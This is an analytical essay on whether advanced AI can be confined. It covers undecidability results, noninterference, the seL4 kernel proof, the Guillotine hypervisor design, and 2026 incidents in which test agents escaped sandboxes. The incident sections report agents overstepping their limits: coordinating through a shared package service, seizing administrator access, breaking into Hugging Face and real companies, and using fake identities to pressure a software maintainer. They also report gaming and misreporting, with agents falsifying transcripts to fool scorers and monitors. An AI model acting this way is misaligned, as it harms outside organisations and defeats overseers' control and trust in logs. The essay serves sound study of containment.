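*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of predicting whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can predict this correctly for every program and input. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

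Alfonseca and colleagues define two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm humans, and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and lets it run if it returns "false". D can be as complex as the state of the world.

To show that nobody can write Harm, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and input I, and does two things:

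1. It runs T on I.
2. If T stops, it runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people.

The first step harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true exactly when T stops on input I.

Anyone who had a working version of Harm could use it to solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no program can compute Harm correctly in every case.

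For example, T might check the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. One would have to prove the conjecture to declare this version of HaltHarm harmless.

The proof doesn't depend on intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input and can perform at least one harmful operation. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Confinement in Yampolskiy's sense, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to predict harm.

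### Does it matter how a program reaches its answer?

A related result, Rice's theorem, covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have the property and others don't, no general procedure can decide which programs have it.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* objects that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to containment, because the theorem covers only properties that depend on what answers a program gives, and containment also depends on how the program runs. Suppose two programs always give the same answers, but one of them first writes a secret into its working memory and erases it. Anyone who can read the memory can learn the secret, so only the other program is contained. The paper concludes that it remains open whether a general procedure could identify contained machines.

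A property can be undecidable even if Rice's theorem does not apply to it, as the paper shows. For example, whether a machine has a given number of internal states and stops on every input depends partly on how the machine is built, so the theorem does not apply. Still, no general procedure can decide this for every number of states.

The direct argument by Alfonseca and colleagues also seems to hold despite the objection. A program that runs T without leaking anything, then prints a secret if T stops, is contained exactly when T never stops, so a general test for containment would solve the halting problem too. This assumes that a program can run T without leaking anything, which seems plausible but depends on the definition of a leak. The question therefore looks less open than the paper suggests.

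### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out a test that always finishes and is right about every program. Operators can manage with less than that.

Operators can refuse to run any program they cannot verify. A crude test might block every program whose code contains a call to HarmHumans. If that routine is the only source of harm, the test blocks every harmful program, and its only mistakes are to block harmless ones, such as HaltHarm with a T that never stops. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in the best case we must accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is true of the total error rate, but the rate at which harmful programs are let through can be zero. Blocking harmless programs makes the system less useful, and the theorem doesn't determine how much usefulness must be lost.

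Operators can also restrict the kinds of program they run. For instance, a program whose loops all repeat a fixed number of times always stops. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers already verify restricted programs for uses such as train scheduling, but think this approach cannot help with superintelligence. They expect a superintelligent machine to use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input, since it could not otherwise help with problems like epidemics and poverty. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what useful machines need, not part of the theorem.

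Present-day language models already meet one such restriction. They always stop, because a model does a limited amount of calculation to choose each token and operators can cap the number of tokens. But there are far too many possible inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody has a precise definition of harm to check the outputs against, either. In practice, these obstacles may be as serious as the halting problem, which no method can solve, but better methods could reduce them.

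Even a very small program can be hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The record-holder with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps, and the six-state record when they wrote was more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. At that time, mathematicians believed, but had not proved, that about 40 five-state machines ran forever. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. No single method works for every number of states, but people can still solve particular cases.

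A third option is to block harmful outputs as they occur. A monitor can let HaltHarm run and refuse the call to HarmHumans if it comes, without having to predict whether T will stop. This works in the example because the harmful step is labelled. A real system might do harm with an email that looks like any other, which the monitor would have to recognise as harmful. The monitor could block every email, but as Chalmers pointed out, a useful system needs some output.

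The proof assumes that T can do no harm without contact with the world, so it treats isolation as effective. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce their question by supposing that containment works perfectly and asking whether experts could then verify that the system is harmless. The theorem shows that there is no perfect general test for deciding which systems to release. Despite the paper's title, it does not show that a superintelligence would escape.

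### Yampolskiy's broader case

Yampolskiy argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that no method, including confinement, can fully control advanced AI. He thinks we can hope to make AI safer, but not completely safe.

He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He says it is generally agreed that confinement, off switches and tripwires are at best temporary measures against such a system. He also relies on the claim that we will have only one chance to solve the worst case, and holds that partial safety doesn't exist when humanity's survival is at stake.

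None of these premises follows from the halting problem. How long a container will hold depends on how quickly the system finds flaws compared with how quickly people repair them. Whether there is only one chance depends on whether the first failure can be reversed. Both are empirical questions, and experience with less capable systems gives some evidence, though perhaps not much.

Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a self-improving superintelligence, because a solution to it would also solve the easier ones. But a method that fails in that case may still work against a weaker system. He accepts that people can completely verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program that doesn't learn. He leaves the cases between these extremes, which presumably include the systems that companies confine today, for future work.

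The claim about partial safety also seems too strong. Confinement that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 1 per cent might still leave too much risk to justify running a system, but it would be worth having if somebody was going to run the system anyway.

Yampolskiy's earlier version, *On Controllability of AI*, reproduces another writer's proof that the "global control problem" has no solution. Even if someone builds an AI system and proves it safe, somebody else could extract its program, remove the safeguards and distribute copies that nobody can recall. This shows that making one system safe doesn't make every system safe. It gives no reason to think that a particular container will leak, because a person, not the system, spreads the copies.

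The same paper quotes several people who think control may be possible. Yudkowsky points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from being unable to see a solution. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it has no solution. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has proved the control problem solvable either, and that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it.

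Much of this optimism concerns alignment. Baumann, for example, puts the chance of successful alignment at about 80 per cent, partly because designers can choose an AI's goals. That gives little reason for optimism about confinement, which people want mainly for systems whose goals they don't trust.

### Defining noninterference

To prove that a system is secure, one first has to state exactly what it must not do. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a definition for a machine whose users issue commands and see outputs. Let w be any sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees afterwards. Let p(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if

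out(w, u) = out(p(w), u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

In other words, the users in G′ see what they would have seen if G had done nothing.

Suppose a confined system writes 3 to a file, an observer writes 5, the system writes 9, and the observer then reads. If each uses its own file, the observer reads 5 whether or not the system's commands are deleted. If they share a file, the observer reads 9, but would read 5 if the system's commands were deleted, so the system interferes with the observer.

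The same idea applies to a single program with a secret input and a public one. This program satisfies noninterference if an observer sees only the output:

```
total = secret + public
output = 2 × public
```

If the public input is 5, the output is 10 whatever the secret is. The program uses the secret, but nothing that the observer sees depends on it. The next program does not satisfy noninterference:

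```
output = 2 × public
if secret > 100 then output = output + 1
```

With the same public input, the output is now 11 if the secret is above 100 and 10 otherwise, so the observer learns one bit. If the first program waited a minute whenever the secret was above 100, an observer who timed it would learn the same bit, but the program would still satisfy a definition that ignores time.

One sequence of commands is enough to show that a system violates noninterference, but testing cannot cover all the sequences that must be safe. Goguen and Meseguer therefore suggest a proof by induction, which shows that each possible command preserves noninterference no matter how many commands came before it.

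No general procedure can check every program for noninterference. A program could run another program, T, and reveal the secret only if T stopped. Checking that program would require deciding whether T stops, which no general procedure can do for every T. People can still prove noninterference for particular programs, as the first example shows.

A useful confined system has to affect what its operators see, so complete noninterference is too strict. Goguen and Meseguer also define a policy under which two groups may communicate only through a chosen set of commands. No other command from one group may change what the other group sees. This policy is very close to confinement, with the chosen commands as the authorised channels.

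Their definition also allows a policy in which information can flow from one user to a second and from the second to a third, but not directly from the first to the third. Such a policy could let a confined AI send its answers to the operators only through a filter.

The policy does not restrict what the authorised commands carry, so an AI that hid a message in a permitted answer would comply with it. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude information that users get outside the system and secrets they deduce from information they are allowed to have.

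### A proof about a real kernel

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a version of noninterference for a working microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs. They believed theirs was the first complete computer-checked proof of this kind for the code of a general-purpose microkernel. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C that make up seL4.

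The kernel places programs in separate partitions. According to the proof, which rests on certain assumptions, information passes between partitions only as the chosen policy allows. A partition can hold a modified copy of Linux and its applications, none of which has to be verified. This partly answers the objection that verification works only for restricted programs, because only the kernel has to be simple enough to verify.

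Murray and colleagues assume that all the software in the partitions is malicious and colludes to break the policy. They also assume that it knows the code and configuration of the whole system, and that it can run any instructions and try any call to the kernel. The proof therefore covers everything a more intelligent program could do, as long as the program stays within what the proof models, and under that condition it could never find a forbidden storage channel through the kernel.

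The proof builds on earlier work, which took about 25 person-years and showed that the C code does only what a simpler, abstract specification allows. Murray and colleagues proved noninterference for the specification and then extended the result to the code. They estimate that this approach reduced the effort about tenfold.

No leak found during the proof required changes to the kernel's code, but some functions turned out to be ones that operators must not allow between partitions. For example, when one partition deletes a capability (a token that gives a program access to something), another partition can sometimes notice. Some of these cases were not obvious beforehand. For storage channels through this kernel, the proof supplies the rigorous method that Lampson lacked.

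### Hardware, set-up and time

The proof assumes a single processor in a physically secure place. Operators must also disable direct memory access, which lets devices read or write memory directly, and keep hardware interrupts from reaching the partitions. When the computer starts, an initial program with complete authority creates the partitions and then removes itself. The guarantee begins only after this program has done this correctly.

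seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further assumptions. They include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The hardware must behave as the model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. The treatment of virtual memory also relies on people having identified all the necessary conditions, because the computer-checked proof doesn't force them to be complete. On some processors, the developers have removed one of the original assumptions by using automatic tools to verify the compiled code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

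Timing channels are the largest gap. The kernel runs the partitions in a fixed order and gives each a fixed amount of time, so its choice of which to run next reveals nothing. But a program can call the kernel just before its time is up, and the call may delay the next partition. Murray and colleagues say that operators could close this channel by refusing calls near the end of each period, provided they know the longest a call can take. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe an analysis that gives an upper limit on that time for seL4.

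Other timing channels come from the hardware. Murray and colleagues argue that operators can reduce the capacity of timing channels on modern commodity hardware but cannot eliminate them. The seL4 developers acknowledge that their hardware model doesn't include every channel, and that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

### From the kernel to a confined AI

Leading AI models run on clusters of many computers with graphics processors, so the proof for a single processor doesn't cover them. Graphics processors also normally use direct memory access, which the proof excludes. Murray and colleagues suggest that this restriction might be relaxed with hardware that limits the memory a device can reach. Someone would still have to extend the guarantee to the network, the graphics software and the programs that manage the cluster.

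The proof could cover much more of a very strict oracle. Suppose a small model runs on one ordinary processor, in a partition that can send information only to a filter. The filter has its own partition and passes on only "yes" or "no". A third partition displays the answer at a fixed time. The kernel proof rules out storage channels through the kernel that would bypass the filter, and the filter is short enough for people to verify. If the assumptions about the hardware and set-up hold, the two proofs together would cover nearly the whole path from the model to the screen, though they would not show whether the answer was true.

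A browsing assistant's policy has to let information flow from the model to the web. The kernel could still stop the assistant from reading another customer's partition. But if the assistant may read a document and contact a website, it can include the document in its request without breaking the policy. The kernel would also enforce a policy in which an operator had allowed the wrong connection.

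## How well has confinement held in practice?

In 2026, operators allowed connections they should have blocked. That summer, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests reached real outside systems from environments run by OpenAI, by a contractor to OpenAI and Anthropic, and by the British government. The organisations have published detailed accounts, which are the best evidence so far of how confinement works in practice, though most of this evidence comes from the operators whose confinement failed.

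### How laboratories confine agents

An agent needs a computer to run the commands it writes, and laboratories usually give it a container or a virtual machine. Programs in a container have their own files but share the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so it puts more software between the agent and the host.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the system it had used until July. Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the network separately, so it could vary access by task. Some tasks allowed no internet access, while others allowed limited browsing through a central cache. Because agents often have to install software, many could also use an internal package service, which downloaded software components from public sites and supplied them to the agents. The service was meant to keep agents from contacting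 those sites directly, but it could itself communicate with both the agents and the internet.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used virtual machines to separate agents from its other systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it allowed internet access in cybersecurity tests but imposed detailed network restrictions in all other tests. Anthropic ran its tests on dedicated computers with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems, and hired outside companies to build some of the test environments.

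Logging is meant to catch what the other layers miss. OpenAI had tools that looked for unusual network activity and separate software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the monitoring of written reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the tests that went wrong.

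Cybersecurity tests depend on confinement more than ordinary use does. Testers switch off the filters that normally stop a model from attacking computers, to find out what it can do. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges, this is safe only if the environment confines the model.

### A machine designed to hold a hostile model

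An ordinary virtual machine shares a processor with its hypervisor, the software that controls it, so a program in the virtual machine may learn about the hypervisor through covert channels in the processor. *Guillotine* treats this leak as unacceptable.

The proposal therefore gives the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores and separate memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, inspect or change their contents, wipe them, or cut their power. The model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory and can't directly operate a network card, disk or graphics processor. Instead, the model writes each request into a shared area of memory. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it seems reasonable, carries it out and returns the result.

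This separation makes the hypervisor simpler, which should help with the formal proof of correctness that *Guillotine* calls for. But the design still relies on a separate detector to judge correctly whether the model is misbehaving, and *Guillotine* doesn't specify how that detector works.

If the detector or the human administrators find a problem, the hypervisor can move the model between six levels of isolation. The second restricts or records more of what the model sends and receives. The third cuts off all its communication but keeps its cores powered so that the hypervisor can examine them. If electronic isolation fails, physical measures include mechanically disconnecting the network cables and flooding the data centre. Important decisions require a vote among the administrators, so persuading one gatekeeper would not be enough. The proposal also calls for laws requiring developers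 to run dangerous models on such machines.

*Guillotine* is a design paper from a 2025 workshop on operating systems. The full protection it describes requires specially designed processors, so a laboratory couldn't get it by installing software alone. Some parts of the design closely resemble features of existing products. Apple's devices, for example, already use a similar method to protect the kernel's code from changes.

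The design assumes that the hostile model has finished training and is in service. The failures of 2026 happened during training and testing.

### The failures of 2026

The table compares the restrictions that operators intended with the ones they had actually set up.

| Tests | Intended restriction | Actual restriction | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests | No open internet access and no contact between agents | Agents shared a package service that could reach the internet | The package service |
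| A contractor's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | No internet access | The internet connection was open | The set-up of the environment |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Internet access for downloading tools, and attacks only on simulated networks | The internet connection was open for any purpose | Nothing enforced the limits on use |

### A package service that could reach the internet

OpenAI's problems began in ordinary training, before the cybersecurity tests. In May, some agents received tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. One of them left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used this service and could read what others wrote there, which made it a storage channel in Lampson's terms. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw to make the service contact the internet for them.

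OpenAI had several chances to stop this, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy use brought down the package service, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it.

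OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential that agents had used, and blocked the faults it knew about. The rebuilt service started early on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents again reached the internet through the service.

The repair had removed particular faults, but the service still accepted requests from confined agents and could still reach the internet, so the agents needed only one more fault to get out. Rebuilding the service also erased the agents' messages, but not what the main model had learned while OpenAI trained it during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI found that this training had reinforced attempts to probe the environment, which may have made the model more likely to probe in tests.

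Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests used the improvised message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

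Tasks that agents couldn't solve seem to have driven much of this activity. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of them because mistakes in the test made them impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. An early article in Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary reason. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

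Messages from other agents also weakened some agents' restraint. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run its code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. Biba's rule is meant to prevent an untrusted message from changing what a trusted program does, as happened here. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

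The other layers of confinement gave only partial protection. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service. The controls and the service were supposed to work together, but a fault in the service was enough to defeat both.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster. Investigators linked the two incidents the next day, 55 days after agents first got round the package service's limits to reach the internet. Activity on the message board had already dropped, after many agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't determine.

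Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model. They regained administrator access to the package service using material that earlier agents had left there. Starting each run in a fresh container did not prevent this, because the shared service kept what previous runs had written.

The incident also showed that operators can't always trust their logs. Agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions to fool the scorer, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators rely on the same transcripts, so software beyond the agents' reach should keep a separate record.

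Guillotine would probably have helped with part of this. Its separate cores should make it harder for an agent to take over the machine that confines it. A Guillotine machine also refuses connections from other Guillotine machines, to stop models from working together to improve themselves. But OpenAI's agents didn't need direct connections, because they could leave each other messages using only the permissions needed to install software. Guillotine would have stopped them only if its detector had recognised what those requests were for.

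### An environment that was never closed

When OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. The test environments came from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests. The model's task was to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the model that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

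The models could reach the internet without getting past a barrier. In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, so it attacked the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application.

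The false statement about internet access probably made things worse. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test and behaved badly, whereas the usual worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave well. More realistic tests are harder to recognise, but they may make Mythos 5's mistake more likely, because a model that has seen many realistic simulations has less reason to think that a real company is real.

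Recognising that a target was real didn't always make a model stop. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four runs but never stopped because of it. The research model, the newest of the three, did stop when it realised. Anthropic considers it possible that more advanced models respond better, but cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to what an agent will do when its connection is open and it can't reach its intended target, because many of the runs may not have combined those conditions. It also includes only the break-ins that the review found. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed anything.

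OpenAI (2026) reported a similar accident, in which one of its models broke into a real website from Irregular's test environment, again because a fictional target had the same name. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other laboratories. An outside supplier can give a laboratory more varied tests, but if several laboratories use the same one, a single mistake can undo the confinement of all their models.

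### Limits that existed only in the instructions

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The agents' instructions listed the simulated networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not say what they could use the internet for. No network control restricted them to the intended uses. The tests therefore showed how models behave with an open connection, but gave no evidence about whether blocking that connection would contain them.

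AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These proportions are poor estimates of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left in public.

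In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. As in the AI-box games, the agent tried to manipulate a person, but this person was an outsider who had never agreed to guard an AI system. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

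On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network used to hide the origin of internet traffic. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had no live monitoring designed for this test. Such monitoring might have caught the behaviour earlier.

As at OpenAI, the difficulty of the task seems to have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also exceeded their scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

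Better instructions would probably have prevented some of the harm in these cases. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. But an instruction protects outsiders only if the model understands and follows it, while confinement is supposed to protect them even if the model does neither.

### Escapes or configuration errors?

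Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic says that no model deliberately tried to escape, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It says Claude used an open path, whereas OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw. AISI also says that its agents did not escape their sandbox.

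Anthropic's incidents, like OpenAI's, were escapes by Yampolskiy's definition, because information crossed the boundary without authorisation. The definition does not require intent. It does not count the AISI agents' use of the internet as an escape, because AISI had authorised the connection. If every exchange other than a download counted as an escape, on the grounds that AISI had authorised only downloads, then so would any misuse of an authorised channel, and the word would no longer distinguish a failure of confinement from bad behaviour within its limits.

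The choice of remedy depends more on what caused an incident than on what it is called. Anthropic and Irregular could have found the open connection by checking it before the tests began. OpenAI, by contrast, knew that its package service had internet access, and needed to prevent a fault in that service from giving agents the same access.

Configuration also explains only how the agents could reach outside systems, not why they attacked them. Anthropic concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in order to publish its software fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its environment. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct in AISI's tests "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted. OpenAI blames both its models' misaligned behaviour and its own missing safeguards. Blaming both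 seems the fairest reading of Anthropic's case too. A closed connection would have kept the models from doing harm, and models that stopped at the first signs of a real target would have done much less harm through an open one.

### Halted tests and paused training

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training.

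A halt reliably prevents the stopped systems from doing further harm, but it doesn't make the next test safe. That depends on what the operators change before testing resumes. OpenAI had already taken its package service offline on 5 July, and agents were back on the internet within three days.

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach. AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cybersecurity tests, and its staff will have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI is also introducing live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Anthropic has promised more monitoring and stricter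 checks on suppliers. These measures address the known causes fairly directly, although it will be hard to check that a task is solvable when nobody knows the solution.

### Is there evidence that the changes work?

OpenAI offers two pieces of evidence for its other safeguards. The first is a test, run after the incident, of how readily models attack infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. Running the model with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT service could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold, which is a large improvement if it holds generally. But testers often remove such safeguards to measure what a model can do, so the result is less reassuring for the kind of test that failed. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave some attempts in a test with tens of thousands of agents.

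OpenAI says that its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had studied that incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a different incident. The monitor also depends on models continuing to write down what they intend to do.

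An alert is also not enough by itself, because responders investigated one on 27 June and let the test continue. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI therefore now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule is better for a fast-moving attack because doubt now leads to a pause, but frequent false alarms would make it disruptive.

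Independent reviewers could test such claims, but the METR investigation had a narrower purpose. OpenAI set the period under review, which excluded the earlier training incidents and the later compromise of its own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's technical report or its planned fixes.

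METR also knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this influenced its drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. Anthropic and AISI were both arranging for METR to review their own incidents when they published their accounts. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers. It had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

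All this still depends on companies agreeing to be examined. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, based on what a model can do. Such rules could require outside checks of containment before a test begins, and competitors would have to bear the same cost.

Showing through ordinary use that a new environment is safer would take a long time. An operator would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in to be 95 per cent confident that break-ins happen in fewer than one run in 23,500, the rate in Anthropic's review. This assumes that the runs are independent and that somebody would notice every break-in. OpenAI's agents influenced each other, so their runs were not independent. A record built up with one model also may not apply to a more capable successor.

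Deliberately attacking an environment can reveal its faults in far fewer runs. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack environments continuously. The results will depend on how well those attacks match what later models can do. OpenAI had tested the sandbox that failed in July, but its agents escaped through faults the tests had missed.
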